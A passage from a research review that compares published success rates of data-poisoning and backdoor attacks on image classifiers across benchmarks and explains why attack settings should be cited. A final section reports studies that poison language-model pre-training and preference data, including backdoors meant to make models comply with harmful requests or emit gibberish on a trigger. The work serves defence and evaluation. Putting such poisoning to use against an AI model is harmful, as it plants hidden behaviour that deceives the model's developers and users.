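Attacks that use the same number of poisons may not be equally strong. In *Not All Poisons are Created Equal*, Yang, Liu and Mirzasoleiman (2022) looked for the smallest group of poisons that could make an attack succeed by itself. Against a victim trained from scratch, about 8% of 500 gradient-matching poisons, or 40 images, were enough. In transfer learning with Bullseye Polytope, about 90% of the poisons were needed.

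Their explanation is that small pixel changes can give only a few images the required gradient when that gradient covers every layer of the network. In transfer learning, only the last layer trains, so the gradient has far fewer entries and most images can match it. This would also explain why Sleeper Agent gains so much from choosing its base images, which the benchmark assigns at random.

Results from Han and colleagues fit this account. They tested EPIC, the defense that Yang and colleagues based on it, against gradient matching at 8/255. EPIC removed about 19,400 of the 50,000 training images but only 58 of the 500 poisons. Removing that many images at random would have removed about 194 poisons. The attack's success rate still fell from 75% to 10%, as expected if the 58 included most of the poisons that mattered. Training on 39% fewer images may also have contributed, although the ImageNet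 attack still worked after half the data was removed at random.

### Why the settings belong in the citation

Papers on defenses have reason to test under conditions that favour the attacker, because stopping an attack that already fails proves little. Yang and colleagues and *What Doesn't Kill You Makes You Robust(er)* both assume an attacker who knows the victim's network, optimizer, learning rate and defense. Success rates measured this way without a defense are close to the worst case and should not be compared with a benchmark average that includes networks the attacker did not prepare for. For example, the 75% from Han and colleagues is comparable with the benchmark's 45% on ResNet-18 but not with its 26% average.

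Published success rates for gradient matching run from 7% to 75%, even with CIFAR-10, training from scratch, 1% of the data poisoned and a limit of 8/255 all held constant. A citation such as "succeeds 26% of the time on the benchmark" therefore omits most of what determines the number. A usable citation also names the victim's network, the networks used to make the poisons, and the number of trials. For transfer learning, it must add the size of the training set and the data used to pre-train the extractor, since a later paper can follow "the benchmark" and still change both.

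## Checking the result against later benchmarks

Several other groups have tested poisoning attacks on image classifiers under common conditions. Such a study can show a drop in success rate only if it re-runs a published attack and compares the result with the original rate or a reproduced baseline. If the researchers build their own attacks, their results show how success varies with the conditions, but not whether an earlier rate was too high.

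The image studies below all test backdoors, so they cannot confirm or contradict the low scores of Feature Collision and Convex Polytope. Most of these backdoors also change labels, whereas every attack in the 2021 benchmark keeps labels correct. Wrong labels help the attacker because the trigger is the only feature that predicts them.

### Borrowed triggers in new attacks

In *Systematic Evaluation of Backdoor Data Poisoning Attacks on Image Classifiers*, Truong, Jones and colleagues (2020) tested four triggers on three networks. The victim fine-tuned the networks from ImageNet weights on CIFAR-10 or on Flowers, a set of 4,242 photographs of five kinds of flower. Two triggers were black squares, one in a fixed place and one in a random place. The other two covered the whole image. The sine trigger was a faint pattern of stripes, and the researchers built the low-variance trigger from patterns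 that hardly vary within the training set.

Poisons with wrong labels replaced 10% of the images in the attacker's chosen class. On CIFAR-10, that was about 300 of 30,000 training images. The success rates were:

| Trigger | CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | CIFAR-10, NasNet | CIFAR-10, NasNet-Mobile | Flowers, ResNet-50 | Flowers, NasNet | Flowers, NasNet-Mobile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square, fixed place | 74% | 74% | 67% | 75% | 65% | 33% |
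| Square, random place | 61% | 53% | 43% | 64% | 58% | 15% |
| Sine | 90% | 63% | 79% | 24% | 18% | 14% |
| Low-variance | 55% | 6% | 16% | 26% | 6% | 12% |

The success of backdoor attacks that use wrong labels can also depend heavily on the victim's network and data. With ResNet-50, the sine trigger succeeded 90% of the time on CIFAR-10 and 24% of the time on Flowers. The low-variance trigger's success rate on CIFAR-10 fell from 55% to 6% when NasNet replaced ResNet-50.

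However, none of these gaps is a drop from a published rate. Truong and colleagues took some trigger patterns from earlier papers but did not reproduce those papers' experiments. For example, the sine pattern comes from an attack called SIG, in which the poisoned examples keep their correct labels.

The averages are also rough. Each CIFAR-10 figure comes from ten models, one for each class the attacker might choose, and each Flowers figure comes from five. For the fixed square on ResNet-50 with Flowers, the average in the table is 75%, but it was 82% in a separate experiment that used the same trigger, network and dataset with ten models per class.

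Truong and colleagues also varied the number of classes from which the attacker takes the poisoned images, which the 2021 benchmark did not. On CIFAR-10 with the sine trigger, poisons from a single class gave success rates of 58% on ResNet-50, 27% on NasNet and 40% on NasNet-Mobile. The same number of poisons spread over all the other classes gave 97%, 73% and 85%. Truong and colleagues suggest that a network learns a trigger better when it appears on many kinds of image. The test set may also explain part of the gap. If it contained images from every class except the attacker's target class, most of them came from classes that the single-class attack did not poison.

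### A benchmark tuned to published results

Wu, Chen and colleagues re-ran eight published backdoor attacks in *BackdoorBench* (2022), testing each alone and against nine defenses, at five poisoning rates from 0.1% to 10%, on five networks and four datasets. Only 800 of the 8,000 runs measure an attack without a defense. Their extended version (2024) covers 12 attacks, 16 defenses and four networks. Its 11,492 runs do not cover every combination, which would take 16,320 runs if each attack were also tested without a defense.

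In the 2022 version, only SIG and Clean-Label Backdoor keep correct labels. The other six attacks change the labels, and two of those also assume that the attacker controls training.

The choice of attack settings in BackdoorBench limits its use as a check on published success rates. According to the *Supplementary Material of "BackdoorBench"*, Wu and colleagues used the original papers' recommended settings. Where a paper recommended none, they searched for settings that gave results comparable to the published ones under the same conditions, then kept those settings for all other tests. This is a sensible way to build a baseline, and it resembles what Schwarzschild and colleagues did, but searching for settings that match published results is a poor test of whether those results hold up. Wu and colleagues also left out attacks that were hard to implement or reproduce, which are the ones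 most likely to fall short of their published rates.

The benchmark can still show how an attack's results change from one dataset to another. One of its attacks is BadNets, which pastes a small patch onto images and changes their labels. With 5% of the data poisoned, a white patch of 3 by 3 pixels worked less well on CIFAR-100 and on GTSRB, a set of traffic signs in 43 classes, than on CIFAR-10. The attack worked better again on TinyImageNet, where the patch was larger. Results for Blended, which overlays a faint picture on the whole image, varied least between datasets.

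The effect of the network depended on the attack. With 1% of the training data poisoned, BadNets did especially well on VGG-19, while three attacks with less visible triggers generally did worse on it than on the other two networks compared. A tester who used only VGG-19 would therefore overrate BadNets and underrate the other three.

A faint trigger is a plausible cause of Clean-Label Backdoor's low score in the 2021 benchmark, which may have limited the trigger to 8 steps out of 255. The 2022 settings limit the perturbation underneath the trigger to 8/255 but control the trigger's visibility separately. In the July 2024 revision of *BackdoorBench*, the attack's success rate fell considerably when the trigger's strength dropped below 0.2 of full visibility, or about 51 steps.

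### Did the victims train with augmentation?

Wu and colleagues appear to have used data augmentation, although they write that they used basic training without it. Their CIFAR-10 victim model, a ResNet-18 variant called PreAct-ResNet18, classified 93.90% of clean test images correctly. The ResNet-18 in the 2021 benchmark reached 87% without crops and flips and 95% with them.

In the 2024 versions, the researchers also found that the network learned the BadNets poisons more slowly than clean images, and they suggest that augmentation during training cut off the small patch. They then moved the patch at test time. On CIFAR-10, a backdoor trained with the patch in the top-left corner also responded to a patch in the top-right corner, but not to one in either bottom corner. Random left-to-right flips during training would have this effect.

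If the victims did train with crops and flips, the BadNets result contrasts with the 2021 benchmark. The BadNets network learned the patch slowly but ended with a high success rate. In the benchmark, Clean-Label Backdoor, which also uses a small patch in one corner, succeeded in only 1% of trials once the victim used crops and flips. The wrong labels in BadNets may explain the difference, since they force the network to learn the trigger or memorise each poison separately.

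### Published backdoors in transfer learning

Abad, Tajalli and colleagues (2023), in *SoK*, re-ran three label-changing attacks in transfer learning. Besides BadNets, they tested SSBA, which hides a slightly different pattern in each image, and WaNet, which warps each image slightly. The victim used one of four pre-trained networks and kept most of that network's layers frozen. The attacker poisoned between 0.5% and 2% of the training images, and the researchers repeated each experiment five times.

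With 2% of the data poisoned, the highest success rates were 99% for BadNets, 90% for SSBA and 59% for WaNet. With 0.5% poisoned, the highest rates were 50% for SSBA and 12% for WaNet.

Even those low figures may be too high, because of how Abad and colleagues count successes. They put the trigger on every test image, apparently including those that already belong to the attacker's class. On a dataset with $K$ equal classes, a model with no backdoor would then score about $1/K$. If the model recognises all images of the attacker's class, a reported rate $r$ corresponds to a success rate on the other images of

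$$s=\frac{r-1/K}{1-1/K}.$$

On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, a reported 12% would mean a real success rate of about 2%, and a reported 59% would mean about 54%. This explanation fits the rates of failed attacks, which are around 10% for several attacks on ten-class datasets and near 0% for those on TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes.

WaNet's 59% success rate is lower than the rates above 90% in a later re-run against victims trained from scratch. The frozen layers may not explain the gap, because the re-run also differed in poisoning 10% of the data. Abad and colleagues did not reproduce any original experiment before changing the conditions, so there is no baseline for measuring how much each change contributed.

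Abad and colleagues' clearest result on frozen layers comes from AlexNet. BadNets had a success rate of nearly 0% when every layer except the last was frozen. It began to work once the victim also trained the other layers of AlexNet's classifier, the part after the convolutional layers. They conclude that backdoors are easier to plant when the victim trains from scratch, although all their main experiments used transfer learning.

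The 2021 benchmark supports that conclusion for Clean-Label Backdoor, but the opposite holds for feature-collision attacks. Switching from transfer learning to training from scratch therefore makes a victim safer against Feature Collision but may make them more vulnerable to a backdoor.

Trigger size also mattered, as it had in 2021. With 1% of CIFAR-10 poisoned, widening a black patch from 6% to 8% of the image raised the success rate on ResNet-152 from 40% to over 90%. The researchers had enlarged the images to 128 pixels across, so the difference was only two or three pixels on each side.

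### Clean-label attacks at two poisoning rates

The most direct check on Clean-Label Backdoor comes from a defense paper, *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling*, by Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), a different group from the Zhu and colleagues who proposed Convex Polytope. They ran ten published attacks using each attack's released code and first measured each one without a defense. They trained the victim models from scratch on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs with SGD.

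At a poisoning rate of 10%, the reported success rates are 48.18% for SIG and 1.78% for Clean-Label Backdoor. The 10% is a share of the attacker's chosen class, so the attacker made 500 poisons, or 1% of the whole training set, as in the 2021 benchmark's from-scratch tests.

| Attack | 500 poisons (10% of the class) | 2,500 poisons (50% of the class) |
|---|---|---|
| SIG | 48.18% | 70.50% |
| Clean-Label Backdoor | 1.78% | 95.44% |

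The 1.78% is close to the 1% that Clean-Label Backdoor scored in the 2021 benchmark. The victim in the main experiment was WRN-16-1, a small network that classified 91.19% of clean images correctly. If its errors were spread evenly, it would give the attacker's label to about 1% of images from other classes without any poisons, so the attack had almost no effect.

This result is the closest thing to independent confirmation of the drop. The victim models were probably trained with augmentation, since the ResNet-18 models in the same paper are about 94% to 95% accurate. The reproduced baseline in the 2021 benchmark, which used no augmentation, reached a success rate of 86% with 500 poisons. A rate of 1.78% would be surprising for the original paper's four-corner trigger, which worked with augmentation and 300 poisons.

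The 95.44% result shows that Clean-Label Backdoor can still work under these training conditions, but it needs more poisons. The 2021 benchmark could not show this because its from-scratch tests never used more than 500. An attacker would find it hard to place 2,500 poisons, since that is half of the class.

### Label-changing attacks on the same victims

Zhu, Wang and colleagues also give rates for two larger networks. In the table below, the label-changing attacks poisoned 10% of the training set, or 5,000 images. SIG and Clean-Label Backdoor poisoned half of one class on WRN-16-1, and presumably on the other networks too.

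| Attack | Labels | WRN-16-1 | ResNet-18 | PreAct-ResNet18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | Changed | 99.93% | 100% | 100% |
| Blended | Changed | 98.63% | 99.76% | 99.61% |
| WaNet | Changed | 92.27% | 95.84% | 97.36% |
| Dynamic | Changed | 85.03% | 95.18% | 92.74% |
| SIG | Kept | 70.50% | 64.79% | 78.36% |
| Clean-Label Backdoor | Kept | 95.44% | 94.73% | 45.89% |

Dynamic, which generates a different trigger for each image, is the only label-changing attack with a success rate below 90%. SIG and Clean-Label Backdoor, which keep the correct labels, range from 46% to 95%. The label-changing attacks also had twice as many poisons, so labels alone do not explain the difference. Narcissus exceeded 95% on all three networks even though it keeps the correct labels.

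Clean-Label Backdoor lost 49 points between ResNet-18 and PreAct-ResNet18, which differ mainly in the order of operations within each block. SIG gained 14 points from the same change. The paper gives no error margins, so some of these differences may be variation between training runs. Even so, a tester who used only one of these networks would have reached a very different view of Clean-Label Backdoor depending on which one they picked.

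Label-changing attacks can also fail. Zhu, Wang and colleagues tested BadNets on three vision transformers, a newer type of image network, while fine-tuning them on ImageNet. With 1% of the data poisoned, the attack succeeded 97.02% of the time on the largest network but only 0.15% and 0.19% on the two smaller ones. With 10% poisoned, it exceeded 97% on all three. A label-changing backdoor can have the same kind of threshold as Clean-Label Backdoor, and testing only at 10% would not reveal it.

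A clean-label attack, which leaves labels unchanged, is also limited to 10% of the training set on CIFAR-10, 1% on CIFAR-100 and 0.5% on TinyImageNet if it poisons only one class. In a benchmark that tests every attack at 5%, such an attack would have to poison half a class on CIFAR-10 and could not reach 5% on the other two datasets. Results for clean-label attacks should state the number of poisons and their share of both the class and the whole training set.

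### How failed attacks disappear from the record

Zhu, Wang and colleagues raised the poisoning rate for SIG and Clean-Label Backdoor from a tenth of the class to half because the attacks were too weak at the lower rate. This is reasonable in a paper about a defense, but the main table shows a 95.44% success rate for Clean-Label Backdoor, while the 1.78% success rate at the lower poisoning rate appears only in the appendix.

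Changing the number of poisons in just two attacks can have a large effect on the average success rate. Across the ten attacks on WRN-16-1, the mean without a defense is 93.21%. It would have been about 82% if SIG and Clean-Label Backdoor had stayed at 500 poisons each.

Other papers leave out weak attacks. *Countering Backdoor Attacks in Image Recognition* (2024), a survey that tested 16 defenses in 288 attack scenarios, used the default settings from BackdoorBench and excluded an attack called LIRA after poor results in the first experiments. The cause could be a flaw in the attack, the code or the settings, and readers of the final tables would not learn of the problem.

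A new defense paper that copies its attacks and settings from such studies will start from high success rates. *SoK* (2025), a review of how researchers evaluate backdoor defenses, found that 1% and 5% are the most common poisoning rates in the literature. Clean-Label Backdoor succeeded with 2,500 poisons, which is 5% of CIFAR-10, and failed with 500, which is 1%. Papers can therefore correctly report either result, depending on which rate they use.

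The undefended success rates in defense papers are a poor sample for estimating how often published attacks fail. The 2021 benchmark, by contrast, fixed the conditions first and reported each attack's success rate, whether high or low.

### Why high rates on MNIST do not settle the matter

Some papers still report high success rates, often with simple classifiers, on MNIST, a set of small grey images of handwritten digits. Even if these rates are accurate, they are little evidence about the drop measured in the 2021 benchmark.

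The images are unusually favourable to a trigger. Most of each picture is black, so a white patch in a corner stands out and never occurs in clean data. Abad and colleagues found that white corner patches worked on MNIST while black ones mostly failed, because the corners were already black. On TinyImageNet, whose pictures have varied backgrounds, corner patches usually had success rates of around 0%. Patches in the middle worked better on TinyImageNet, although small triggers on MNIST worked less well in that position.

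Simple classifiers also remove the main difficulty for attacks that compute their poisons, which is approximating the victim's training. A high success rate against a support vector machine, for example, does not show whether such an approximation would work against a deep network.

A fair test on MNIST could still show a drop in success rate if it re-ran a published MNIST attack and changed one condition at a time. Patch size, for example, can make a large difference. Abad and colleagues found that on AlexNet, a patch covering 4% or 6% of the image's width succeeded about 10% of the time, the rate expected without a backdoor, while a patch covering 8% could reach 80%.

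### What later clean training removes

The 2021 benchmark measures success right after the victim trains on the poisoned data, but many developers then train the model further on data they trust. Truong and colleagues tested the effect of this further training by fine-tuning each poisoned model on a clean dataset a quarter the size of the poisoned dataset. On CIFAR-10, average success rates were all 9% or lower after fine-tuning, and the sine trigger's rate on ResNet-50 fell from 90% to 6%. On Flowers, the highest remaining rate was 18%. Clean accuracy hardly changed. Triggers that covered the whole image could survive fine-tuning if the attacker made them strong enough, but they were then easy to see.

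Training on clean data does not always work this well. BackdoorBench fine-tuned its models on clean data equal to 5% of the training set. For several attacks, the success rate after fine-tuning rose with the poisoning rate and then fell sharply, so the backdoors survived best at medium poisoning rates.

Wu and colleagues took models poisoned with the Clean-Label Backdoor attack and fine-tuned them on clean images. With 5% of the training data poisoned, the model classified 99% of the clean images correctly before fine-tuning, and fine-tuning barely changed its internal activity. With 10% poisoned, it classified only 92% correctly, and fine-tuning changed its internal activity much more. They suggest that a model with little left to learn from the clean data receives only small updates, which leave the backdoor in place.

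Whether the victim model was pre-trained may also matter. Zhu, Wang and colleagues compared the feature vectors of BadNets poisons in two ResNet-18 networks. The poisons formed a fairly separate group in the network pre-trained on ImageNet, but were mixed in with the clean images in the one trained from scratch. They argue that a backdoor is easier to separate from a model's normal behaviour if the model learned that behaviour before the attack.

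### Language models and federated learning

Language models usually receive clean training after the poisoning, because developers train them first on web text, then on chosen examples and on human preferences between answers. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) built their own attacks and poisoned 0.1% of the web text for models with up to 7 billion parameters. Three of the four attacks still had a measurable effect after the later training, and one of these, which made the model produce gibberish, persisted even when only 0.001% of the text was poisoned. The attack meant to make the model obey harmful requests did not persist.

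The attacker's goal could explain that difference. Later training usually includes many examples of refusing harmful requests, which counteract a backdoor that makes the model comply with them, but it rarely includes anything that would teach the model to stop producing gibberish after an unusual phrase. The number of poisons and the complexity of the behaviour probably matter too. For example, the command-running backdoor that Hu and colleagues tested almost never worked after later training.

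Attackers can also poison the later training itself. *PoisonBench* (Fu, Sharma and colleagues, 2024) tested poisoned preference data on 21 language models. Its attacks either inserted chosen content into answers or made the answers worse when a trigger was present. The effect grew roughly with the logarithm of the share of poisoned data, and larger models were not reliably more resistant. Because *PoisonBench* used its own attack tasks, it shows how vulnerability varies between models but not whether earlier success rates can be reproduced.

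A closer parallel to the 2021 benchmark comes from federated learning, where many devices jointly train one model by sending updates computed from their own data. In *Back to the Drawing Board*, Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021) tested published attacks and stronger ones of their own under conditions typical of commercial systems, where an attacker controls only a very small share of the devices. They found that even simple defenses that need little computation made such systems highly robust, contrary to what earlier papers had suggested. The attacks aimed to lower the model's overall accuracy, so the finding does not apply to backdoors or to attacks on a single chosen image.
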